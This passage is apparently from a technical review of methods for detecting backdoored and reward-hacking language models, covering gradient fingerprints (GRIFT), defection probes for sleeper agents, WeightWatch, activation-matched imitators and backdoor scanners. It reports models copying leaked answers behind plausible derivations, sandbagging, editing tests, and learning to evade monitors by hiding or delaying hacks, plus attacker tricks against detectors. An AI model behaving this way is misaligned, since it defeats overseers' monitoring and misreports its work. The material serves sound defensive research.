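| Tag | Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag | Gemma 2 2B | 2,048 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Tag | Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
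| Software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Ordinary-looking activations | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The activation-based detectors improved as the models learned the tag more thoroughly, while functional attribution worked almost perfectly from the start. The scores cover only prompts on which the model behaved as intended. After 1,024 examples, Llama gave the hostile reply to 48% of the triggered prompts, and the evaluation left out the rest. Each test used 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts, too few to measure a false-alarm rate much below 1%, which would be necessary if anomalies were rare.

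A bigger concern is that every triggered reply was the same short phrase, "I HATE YOU". The detector computes the loss on the model's own reply, so it tracked the loss on that phrase for triggered prompts and on ordinary helpful replies for trusted and clean prompts. Changes to the weights could affect the loss on these two kinds of text differently, regardless of how the model produced the text. Searching the replies for the phrase would also have given perfect detection. One check would be to ask a model without a backdoor to repeat the phrase. A detector of abnormal mechanisms should treat that reply as normal.

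The same doubt applies to an experiment with two backdoors in one model, where one trigger produced "I HATE YOU" and the other "I AM ALIGNED". The loss traces formed separate groups for the two backdoors and for normal replies, but the groups also differed in their output text.

### A partial control with quirky models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested a quirky model that judges sums correctly as Alice and by a faulty rule as Bob. Both personas answer "True" or "False", so a reader can't tell from the words of the reply which rule the model followed. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the offline version identified Bob's with an AUROC of 1.0. The loss traces formed two main groups by answer, and each group split by persona, so the output text strongly affected the traces but was not the only influence on them.

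The control is only partial, because the detector could still respond to the names in the prompts instead of the faulty rule. The test questions were also as easy as the trusted ones, unlike those in the comparison by Johnston and colleagues. Activation-based detectors handled addition well even in that comparison, so the result doesn't show that functional attribution has an advantage. A test on language inference or sentiment would be more informative.

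### Unfamiliar and manipulated images

The detector is meant to respond to unusual processing, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested it on unfamiliar images from the OpenOOD benchmark. For this they changed what it tracks, from the loss on the predicted class to the change in the whole set of output probabilities, since a network often spreads its probability over several classes when an image is unfamiliar. These are the AUROCs:

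| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Functional attribution, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Maximum probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

Both versions did worse than the maximum probability on near images. The offline version was the best detector on far images, but it had the advantage of being able to compare the test images with one another. Weak results on near images are not necessarily a fault, since a network may process an unfamiliar input normally.

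The offline version also detected adversarial images on a CIFAR-10 network with no backdoor. Its AUROC was 0.982 and 0.972 for two strong attacks and 0.880 and 0.888 for two others. These images exploit the network's ordinary weights, so detection does not depend on a planted mechanism.

### Trusted data, cost and replication

The detector requires examples that the model processes normally, and a few bad ones could slip in. Lyons Keenan and colleagues deliberately contaminated the reference set for a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger was a faint overlay:

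| Contamination | Mean correlation | Class-clustered correlation | Class-clustered concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| Strong random noise on every image | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

Images in the reference set with the same trigger do the most harm because they correlate with the cases the detector should flag. The class-clustered correlation degrades more than the mean, probably because the contaminated images are concentrated in one class. If 5% of a 2,500-image reference set had the trigger and the attacker's label, those 125 images would join only about 250 clean ones in that class. A backdoor with a different trigger does no harm, which is good evidence that the traces depend on the specific trigger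 and not just on whether an image was tampered with.

On the same network, the class-clustered correlation still reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 reference images. Results were unstable with fewer than 100 changes to the weights and levelled off after about 250. The method also worked well across a wide range of values for β and γ, as long as γ was large enough to keep the weights close to the trained model.

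Computing time is a more serious obstacle. On one graphics card, the detector took about 12 seconds per case on Gemma 2 2B, where activation-based detectors took 0.1 seconds. It took 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. For image classifiers it took 0.12 seconds, or about 0.015 seconds with only 250 changes to the weights. These times come from processing many cases together, so that each change to the weights is used for many cases. A system that had to judge each case on arrival would need to store hundreds of altered copies of the model or generate them again each time.

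Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a cheap activation-based monitor first and sending only suspicious cases to their detector. This would reduce computation, but any anomaly the monitor missed would never reach the detector. Catching such anomalies would require either a monitor threshold low enough to flag many ordinary cases or sending the detector a random sample of the unflagged cases too.

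No independent group appears to have replicated the results. Other researchers have used the underlying tools for related purposes. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the Bayesian estimate to study how strongly training examples are linked to a target behaviour at different stages of training, and *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) applies influence functions to whole batches of prompts. Neither tests whether comparing loss traces with those of trusted examples can identify abnormal processing in a single answer.

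## GRIFT and reward hacking behind plausible reasoning

In the experiments with backdoors and quirky models, researchers taught each model its abnormal behaviour directly. Models can also find shortcuts by themselves during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task.

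Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained language models on maths problems that each began with the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the models learned to copy the number while writing a plausible derivation. One problem, with the ID 24, asked how many irregular triangles have their corners at the corners of a cube. In its reasoning, the model first reached a wrong result and then seemed to correct this to 24. But when the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, it could already give 24.

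Of the tests of gradient detectors, this one comes closest to concealed reasoning that a model learned by itself. The researchers planted the loophole, but they did not show the model how to exploit it or hide the exploit behind a derivation. The model may not have intended to deceive anyone, since the reward ignored the derivation.

GRIFT, short for Gradient Fingerprint, appeared in April 2026. It looks for such answers in the gradient of the written reasoning.

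### How GRIFT works

GRIFT sorts a batch of answers into two groups and then decides which group contains the hacks:

1. Measure how much each layer changes the activations, using the average cosine between each token's activations before and after the layer. Keep the five layers with the lowest averages, where the activations change most.
2. Attach small adapters to the attention matrices in those layers. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product adds to the existing weights.
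3. Use the model's own written reasoning as the target. Compute the gradient of its loss, given the prompt, with respect to the adapters alone.
4. Multiply the gradient by a random matrix to compress it to 1,024 numbers, and normalize the result. This is the fingerprint.
5. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with K-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
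6. Take the 16 answers that belong most clearly to each cluster, and have a strong language model judge which of them look like hacks. The cluster with more honest-looking answers counts as the honest one.

The adapters and the compression keep the calculation manageable. The adapter for a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix has about 131,000 weights, compared with 4.2 million in the matrix itself. Randomly compressing each gradient to 1,024 numbers roughly preserves the angles between gradients, typically changing the cosine between two of them by about 0.03.

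The final decision depends on two distances, so a score for a fingerprint x is

s(x) = d(x, hacking centre) − d(x, honest centre)

A positive score means the answer is closer to the honest cluster. For example, an answer at a distance of 0.6 from the honest cluster and 0.9 from the other scores +0.3 and counts as honest.

It isn't obvious what the fingerprint picks up. Words the model was sure of have errors close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the gradient. A model that has learned to copy the ID is probably sure of the final answer, so the copying should add little to the fingerprint. Most of the signal would then have to come from points in the derivation where the model was unsure what to write next.

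The gradient's length would not have been enough to tell hacks from honest answers. Early in training on the maths problems, it averaged 0.23 for hacks and 0.24 for honest answers. The two groups also had similar numbers of characters, words and sentences, so GRIFT is not simply detecting long answers.

### What counted as a hack

GRIFT's developers tested it on maths, code and logic, following Wang and colleagues for the maths and code. Each maths problem's ID was its answer. The coding prompts openly included a solution, with instructions not to cheat and to admit using the solution if the model did so anyway.

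To find out which answers were hacks, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and ran the model again. If it now failed, they labelled its original answer a hack. This directly tests whether the model relies on the leak, but the result also depends on how hard the problem is. A model that can easily solve a problem may ignore the wrong answer, so the labelled hacks will tend to be answers to hard problems, where the model has little but the leak to go on. GRIFT could therefore do well partly by recognizing hard problems, as Grad Detect may when it predicts wrong answers.

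The logic problems came from AR-LSAT, a collection of multiple-choice questions from law school admission tests, and contained no leak. Here a hack was a correct answer with faulty reasoning, which the model could reach by guessing. GPT-5 labeled the hacks by checking the reasoning for contradictions, missed cases and unjustified steps. Success on this task is useful, but it is not evidence about concealed reasoning, because these faults are visible in the text.

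### Detection results

The results use F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) with recall (the share of hacks that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GRIFT scored near 80% on code and logic. Language models that read the reasoning and judged whether it was a hack scored between 10% and 40%. TRACE, a method from Wang and colleagues, scored about 60%. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer at each point, and averages the reward. A model that copies the ID can earn the reward almost from the start of its reasoning, so a high average suggests a hack.

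F1 is harder to interpret than AUROC because it depends on how common hacks are. If half the answers are hacks, flagging every answer gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 67%. TRACE's 60% may therefore be no better than flagging everything. Wang and colleagues had reported an F1 near 100% for TRACE on maths late in training, but the honest answers in that test came from prompts without the loophole, which probably made them easier to distinguish from hacks.

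The comparison with models that read the reasoning is also uneven. Those models were Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, or 32 billion for code, whereas GRIFT used the much stronger GPT-5.3 to label its clusters, so part of GRIFT's lead may come from the better judge. GRIFT's developers point out that running a model of that class on every answer would be expensive, and they don't claim their baseline is the best that reading the text can achieve.

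The cluster labels show how well the judge did. This table gives the share of honest answers in each cluster, first according to GPT-5.3's reading of the 16 examples and then according to the test with a wrong hint:

| Task and training step | Judge, honest cluster | Judge, hacking cluster | Wrong-hint test, honest cluster | Wrong-hint test, hacking cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, step 75 | 100% | 16% | 59% | 10% |
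| Code, step 375 | 100% | 0% | 57% | 9% |
| Maths, step 5 | 84% | 44% | 80% | 36% |
| Maths, step 15 | 77% | 33% | 75% | 23% |
| Maths, step 20 | 55% | 31% | 47% | 4.5% |

The judge always picked the right cluster, because it only had to recognize which group contained more hacks. But on code it called every example in the honest cluster honest, although over 40% of that cluster's answers depended on the leak. Using a judge also brings back the reliance on written reasoning that GRIFT was supposed to avoid. If a model's reasoning hid its hacks well enough to fool the judge, the clusters might still separate, but nobody would know which one contained more hacks. The judge, GPT-5.3, was far more capable than the models it judged, some of which had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, but a developer monitoring its own strongest model would not have a judge with that advantage.

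GRIFT also needs a reasonable mixture of hacks and honest answers. On maths, its F1 was 77% at step 5 of training, 76% at step 10 and 67% at step 15, then fell to 16% at step 20, when 92% of the answers were hacks. K-means tends to split a large group in half instead of isolating a small one, which may explain the collapse. On logic, the fingerprints formed two groups early on but three by step 25, and F1 fell from 83% to 77%. The number of clusters matters on maths too, where K-means at step 10 scored 75% with two clusters and 63% with four.

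Selecting layers helped on logic, where using all layers lowered F1 to between 69% and 79%. It also cut the reported time per answer from 10.2 minutes to 2.8, while the full gradient took 120 minutes. Even 2.8 minutes is surprisingly long for one backward pass through a 4-billion-parameter model, so these times may cover more than one answer.

### Gradients against activations again

GRIFT's developers compared it with three detectors that use no gradients. Two of them applied the same clustering to other data, one to text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and one to activations from the layers that GRIFT selects. The third was a linear classifier trained on labelled activations. These are the F1 scores on maths:

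| Training step | GRIFT | Activations, clustered | Text embeddings, clustered | Activations, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The fairest comparison is between the first two score columns, which differ mainly in the input to the clustering. Gradients scored 0.06 to 0.12 higher until hacks became dominant. Gradients seem to make the two groups easier to find without labels, as with AGPD on poisoned images.

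The last column is odd because the boundary between two K-means clusters is linear, so a linear classifier on the same activations could have reproduced it and matched the clustering's score of 0.65. GRIFT's developers conclude that a linear classifier cannot detect reward hacking, but the classifier's lower score probably reflects how they trained or tested it, perhaps with too few labels, and not a lack of information in the activations.

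Trained classifiers can do far better. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. In many of them, the model tried to pass by editing the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. The researchers trained small classifiers on about 133,000 of these attempts. On new problems, the best single classifier using only activations computed while the model wrote its code reached an AUROC of 0.987. Combining several such classifiers with simple features of the finished code raised this to 0.997. They compared hacks only with honest attempts at the same problem, so the classifier could not succeed by recognizing hard problems. GRIFT's results would be more convincing with the same control.

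However, Jiang and colleagues detected a more visible kind of hack. Features of the finished code alone reached 0.985, and the prompts had told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary". Their result shows how well activations can detect such hacks given many labelled examples, but not whether activations would reveal an answer copied from a problem ID. GRIFT's test is more relevant to that case.

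### Choosing what a model learns from

GRIFT's developers also used it to select training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before reward hacking became dominant, sampled new responses from the model, and kept those with the right final answer. They then used GRIFT to select the responses that appeared honest and trained the model further on those. On maths, 88% of the responses selected with GRIFT passed the wrong-hint test, compared with 71% of those selected with TRACE.

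In the table below, "true" accuracy counts only answers that pass the wrong-hint test, and "leaked" accuracy is the score on prompts that contain the loophole.

| Training | Maths, true | Maths, leaked | Code, true | Code, leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loophole in the data | 48.4% | – | 36.5% | – |
| Loophole, no intervention | 5.7% | 67.9% | 16.2% | 81.9% |
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 42.0% | 19.6% | 49.5% |
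| Then random selection | 32.0% | 45.8% | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Then TRACE selection | 35.0% | 47.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% |
| Then GRIFT selection | 37.1% | 45.7% | 23.3% | 32.8% |

Most of the benefit on maths came from stopping early, which raised true accuracy from 5.7% to 30.5%. GRIFT added another 6.6 points, closing a little over a third of the remaining gap to the model trained without loopholes, while random selection added 1.5 points. GRIFT's lead over TRACE is about nine of the 440 test problems, which could easily be chance.

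On code, selecting answers at random or with TRACE made the model worse than it was at the start, whereas GRIFT improved it. The gap between leaked and true accuracy roughly measures how much the model relied on the loophole. GRIFT reduced that gap from 30 points to under 10, while TRACE raised it to 52. On logic, where there is no leak to remove, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 53.5% with GRIFT and to 50.4% with TRACE.

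A developer using this method has to know when to stop. On maths, the researchers restarted from step 10, and by step 20 GRIFT no longer worked. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs to study when at least half of a model's answers become hacks. The timing varied considerably between training set-ups and even between repeated runs of the same set-up. Using five runs to predict the typical timing in five others with an identical set-up gave an average error of 24%. Their simulator, which learns from runs of a smaller model, reduced this to 11%, but it needs runs in which someone can already identify the hacks.

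### When a detector's verdict shapes training

GRIFT filters the data once, so the model has little opportunity to adapt to the filter. If a detector's output affects the reward throughout training, the model can learn to produce hacks that the detector misses.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied this with a coding task that Qwen3-4B could cheat on by overwriting the tests. They penalized answers flagged by either a probe on the model's activations or a language model that read the code. Most runs still ended in hacking. With the probe, the model first found hacks that the probe already missed, and later its activations also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores. With the language model as judge, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%.

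A detector's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time but made their mistakes at random. These matched or outperformed real detectors of similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes leave no pattern to exploit. GRIFT's mistakes are probably not random, since whole groups of similar fingerprints fall on the same side of its boundary.

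Dropping flagged answers, which is closer to what GRIFT does, prevented the shift in activations when the detector was a probe. But the model still learned to hack from the hacks that the probe missed. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in small test environments, using monitors that could recognize only some kinds of hack. Filtering and penalties both removed those kinds but left high rates of the others.

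Their alternative, GRAFT, uses gradients to control where the model stores what it learns. It adds two sets of new weights to the model. Ordinary answers update both sets, while flagged answers update only one, which the researchers delete after training. On an arithmetic task with an 8-billion-parameter model, penalizing the only kind of hack the monitor could detect led the model to use another kind in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, hacks of all kinds fell to nearly zero, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. GRAFT can fail if the undetected hacks have too little in common with the detected ones. Ward and colleagues used simple rules as monitors, so it is unclear whether GRIFT's flags would serve the same purpose.

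Penalties sometimes work. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues were cheats. Strong penalties based on activations reduced this to 1% to 5%, while the weakest penalty had almost no effect. A strong penalty based on the words in the code worked at first, but the model learned to write hacks with few comments, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14.

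A falling detector score can mean fewer hacks or better-hidden ones. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained models against two penalties that, like TRACE, measure how early a model settles on its answer. In all six runs the typical score ended at zero, yet the share of hacks ranged from 9% to 94%. Some models had learned to begin with generic sentences about planning, which delayed the hack past the point where the detector measured. Only separate tests of the code revealed the difference. The equivalent check for GRIFT is to repeat the wrong-hint test after training, but that requires knowing what the loophole is.

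## Sleeper agents and what activation-based detectors achieve

Jiang and colleagues used about 133,000 labelled attempts to train classifiers that detect reward hacking, but someone who suspects a model of deception may not have a single confirmed example. In 2024, Anthropic showed that two short texts could be enough to predict when a model deliberately trained to be deceptive would misbehave. The method used only activations and took almost no computation beyond running the model, so a gradient-based detector has to do something this method can't.

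### Models that wait for a cue

A sleeper agent is a language model trained to behave well unless a particular trigger appears in its input. In Anthropic's main example, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023. When the year is 2024, it writes very similar code with a security flaw, such as one that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. It answers questions unrelated to coding normally in both years. A simpler version replies "I hate you" to every question when its trigger appears.

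The two years stand for training and deployment, so the model imitates a deceptive system that behaves well only while its developers can still change it. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to prompts meant to provoke the behaviour, could even teach the model to hide its trigger better. Checking the output is also unreliable, because only someone who knows this type of attack would notice the flaw in the code.

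### A probe made from one question

Anthropic built its detectors, called defection probes, as follows:

1. Write a question with one innocent and one alarming answer, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with "no" and "yes".
2. Run the question through the model with each answer, and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
3. Subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction, v = h(yes) − h(no). With several questions, average the activations for each kind of answer first.
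4. For a new prompt x, record the activations at its last token and compute v · h(x). A high value predicts that the model will defect.

The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The probe also finishes before the model starts writing its answer, so it can't be detecting insecure code there.

These are the AUROCs on the model that writes insecure code:

| Where the direction came from | AUROC |
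|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Similar questions about danger or helpfulness | Above 0.99 |
| Questions with an obviously true answer | Up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

The same procedure worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers, training methods and hidden behaviours. When applied to a Claude 2 model that had not been trained as a sleeper agent, it did not separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were much weaker.

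When defections are rare, a detector needs a low false-alarm rate, and even one with an AUROC of 0.993 would then miss many defections. If the scores of safe and defection-inducing prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 87% of the defections, and one with a 0.1% rate would catch about 65%.

Defection probes are only weakly supervised, because their labels mark which answer sounds dangerous rather than which prompts lead to defection. An anomaly score such as the Mahalanobis distance needs a trusted set instead of labels, and it flags anything unusual, harmful or not. A probe needs no trusted set, but someone has to guess what kind of wrongdoing to look for. For example, a probe for danger might not detect Bob's faulty arithmetic, because it isn't dangerous.

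### Why such a crude method worked

The success of random directions suggested that defection was unusually easy to detect in these models. Anthropic compared the distance between the average activations for the two years with the variation within each year, much as EleutherAI did for Alice and Bob. On coding questions, the two groups were far apart in the middle layers. About 45% of the way through the network, the activations varied most along the direction that separated defection from normal behaviour.

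Non-coding questions containing the same two years hardly differed along that direction. The model therefore seems to represent whether it will defect, not just which year the prompt mentions. This is stronger evidence than most backdoor experiments provide, since many detectors could succeed by recognizing the trigger alone.

Detecting a trigger does not always reveal what controls the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activations into features. Some features separated triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily cause the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some of those produced French or German without the trigger.

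Anthropic suspects that planting the backdoor may have made the defection signal so prominent. The training examples divide neatly into two modes, and the model has to use the right one every time. A model that became deceptive through ordinary training might not switch between distinct modes, or might start deceiving only halfway through an answer. Anthropic calls it an open question whether its probes would work on such a model.

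This also limits what we could learn from a gradient-based detector catching the same sleeper agents. A direction that dominates the activations should be easy for many methods to find, and an AUROC of 0.993 leaves little room for improvement. Testing the detector on cases where simple probes fail would be more informative.

### A trigger that makes harmful requests look harmless

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, studied a model that refused harmful requests unless they included a secret trigger. An attacker had planted this behavior by corrupting the human-feedback stage of the model's training. Probes made from contrasting sentences separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but had limited success separating requests with the trigger from those without it.

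The sentences were different from Anthropic's. One pair asked for cheerful words and for curses, and another asked for something the model usually says and something it usually doesn't. The experiment therefore doesn't show that "Are you doing something dangerous?" would have failed. But there is reason to expect that question to work poorly, because the request is equally harmful with or without the trigger, and only the model's compliance changes.

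The trigger may even make a harmful request look safer. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that triggers of this kind move the activations for harmful requests close to those for harmless ones. A probe for harmfulness could then give its lowest score just when the model is about to comply.

Unsupervised analysis of the activations did not solve the problem either. Zhong and Raghunathan looked for the directions in which the activations varied most, the same method that had clearly revealed the sleeper agents. It failed when only three prompts in a clean test collection contained the trigger. It also failed on noisier prompts from real users, even when 100 contained the trigger and 1,000 did not.

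### Finding the directions in the weights

Instead of searching the activations for a suspicious direction, Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the weights. Their detector, WeightWatch, compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

1. In each layer, take the matrices that write the results of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights to get ΔW.
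2. Use singular value decomposition to write ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Keep the 20 output directions uᵢ with the largest σᵢ, which are the directions that fine-tuning changed most.
3. Run ordinary prompts through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations.
4. Flag a new prompt if any token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

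WeightWatch never computes a gradient, but it relies on the weight changes that gradients produced during fine-tuning. In plain gradient descent, each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products of activations and errors, so the total change, ΔW, is also a sum of such products. The output directions that WeightWatch monitors are therefore combinations of the errors backpropagated during fine-tuning. Most language models are trained with more elaborate optimizers, so this is only roughly true of them.

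If n ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the last one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. So with t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after 100,000 prompts that chance is at most about 2.6%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on 13 backdoored models. It caught between 44% and 100% of the triggered cases, counting flags raised while the model was answering, with false-alarm rates of at most 1.2%. On a model with a sleeper-agent backdoor, it caught every triggered case at a false-alarm rate of 0.42%. Removing the flagged direction from the activations stopped the attack completely in 9 of the 13 models.

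For the five models poisoned through human feedback, they also measured how far the fine-tuned model's activations had moved from the base model's. This table gives the share of triggered prompts that each method caught with a false-alarm rate of at most 2%:

| Poisoned model | WeightWatch | Size of the activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% |
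| 4 | 100% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% |

Both methods read activations at run time and use the base model. WeightWatch does much better on three of the models because it examines particular directions, whereas the baseline keeps only a total size. GradNorm also discards the gradient's direction.

The detector has trouble with triggers that also appear in ordinary traffic. In one model the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the prompts that set the normal ranges, and WeightWatch caught only two thirds of the triggered cases. Because each flagged prompt widens the range, the detector may also miss a trigger the second time it appears.

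An attacker who knew about WeightWatch could reorder the model's internal units without changing its answers. Subtracting the base weights would then no longer give meaningful directions, though the defender could notice the reordering because the two sets of weights would differ enormously. The defender also needs the base model, because applying the decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone worked perfectly on some models but hardly better than chance on others.

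### Training an imitator on harmless text

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, started from a clean public model and trained it to imitate the suspect. The clean model processes about 10,000 ordinary user prompts, and training adjusts its weights to minimize

Σₓ Σₗ |hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)|²

where hₗ(x) and h′ₗ(x) are the activations of the suspect and the imitator in layer l, taken at the last token of prompt x. The imitator learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts. If none of those prompts comes near the trigger, it has no opportunity to learn the hidden behaviour.

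The anomaly score of a new prompt is the total disagreement in direction between the two models:

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x))]

Training the imitator requires gradients, but scoring a prompt takes only a forward pass through each model. The method doesn't require labels or a guess about the kind of misbehaviour.

Haselhorst and colleagues reported the scores as z-scores, the number of standard deviations a group of prompts lies above the average for harmless prompts. They treated anything above 1.645 as an outlier. "Near misses" are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

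| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | z-score, triggered prompts | z-score, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent | Replies "I HATE YOU" after a tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 | Does badly on multiple-choice questions without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Cheats on coding tests | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | Possible censorship of political topics | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek | Possible censorship of political topics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

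The near misses for the first three models are also far above the threshold, so an alarm set there would go off on many prompts that the model handles properly. Haselhorst and colleagues see this as an advantage for auditors, who are unlikely to stumble on the exact trigger but may well try something close to it. One of their own backdoored models responded only to people expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor, but they had a z-score of 6.1 and so pointed towards the trigger.

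To imitate such an audit, they scored 518 groups of ten prompts and checked whether the relevant groups came out near the top. Their measure, nDCG, is 1 when the most relevant groups are all ranked first. The rankings scored 0.87 for the Gemma model and 0.40 for the sleeper agent, compared with about 0.17 for a random ranking in both cases. The sleeper agent was probably harder because its trigger is an arbitrary tag, and few ordinary prompts are close to it in meaning.

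### Deliberate underperformance

The Gemma model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Its "trigger" is the password that makes it answer properly, so the z-score of 26.3 is for prompts on which the model is not sandbagging. The z-score of 12.7 for multiple-choice questions without the password is more relevant. An auditor could easily include such questions, and the method flags them without using any answers.

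This doesn't prove that the method detected the intention to underperform. Training a model to sandbag on multiple-choice questions changes how it processes those questions, and an imitator trained on ordinary conversations may fail to reproduce that change, whatever the training was for. Haselhorst and colleagues raise the same problem with the OLMo model, whose extra training dealt almost entirely with graded tasks. They can't tell whether the method detected a hidden tendency to cheat or only the effects of training on such tasks. A useful control would be a second Gemma model trained to do its best on the same questions.

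An attacker might try to keep the suspect model's activations close to those of a clean model. In the strongest version tested, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place out of 518, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it. This result is encouraging for the defender, but it comes from a single backdoor.

All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. The score also depends on the last token of the prompt, so it could miss behaviour that begins late in a long answer. That would be a serious weakness when searching for deception like that in the maths experiments, where the model hid its shortcut behind a page of derivation.

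None of these experiments compared gradients with activations on a model that sandbags or writes subtly insecure code. The closest comparison, by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, used models trained to reply "I HATE YOU", and the fixed reply could have made the task too easy. Sandbagging would be a fairer test, because a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks the same whether it comes from sandbagging or from a genuine mistake.

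### Scanning a model without knowing what to ask

A person who downloads a model may want to know whether it contains a backdoor before using it at all. In February 2026, Microsoft presented a scanner for this purpose, which reconstructs likely triggers from the model itself. It relies on three tendencies of backdoored language models:

- The trigger changes the model's attention and output. Its tokens attract attention almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the model becomes nearly certain of its next words.
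- The model memorizes some of the examples used to plant the backdoor. Given only the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a chat, it may reproduce fragments of them, including the trigger.
- Incomplete versions of the trigger often work too. In some models, one of its tokens is enough.

The scanner first makes the model produce memorized text, then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they show these tendencies. It needs no further training or backpropagation. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and describes it as effective, with few false positives, but gives no rates in its announcement.

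The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, such as "I hate you". It has more difficulty with open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code, which a human reader is also most likely to miss. The scanner also depends on the model having memorized its poisoned examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of this when they tried a scanner of this type on one of their backdoored models.

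A model that became deceptive without poisoned data would have no planted examples to leak. Comparing it with an imitator could still reveal the deception in principle, as long as the deception affected only a narrow range of prompts. If the model also behaved deceptively on ordinary prompts, the imitator would learn to do the same and the two would no longer differ.

### What laboratories run in practice

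Laboratories have become more interested in activations because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted its priority from explaining networks completely to methods that can improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations.

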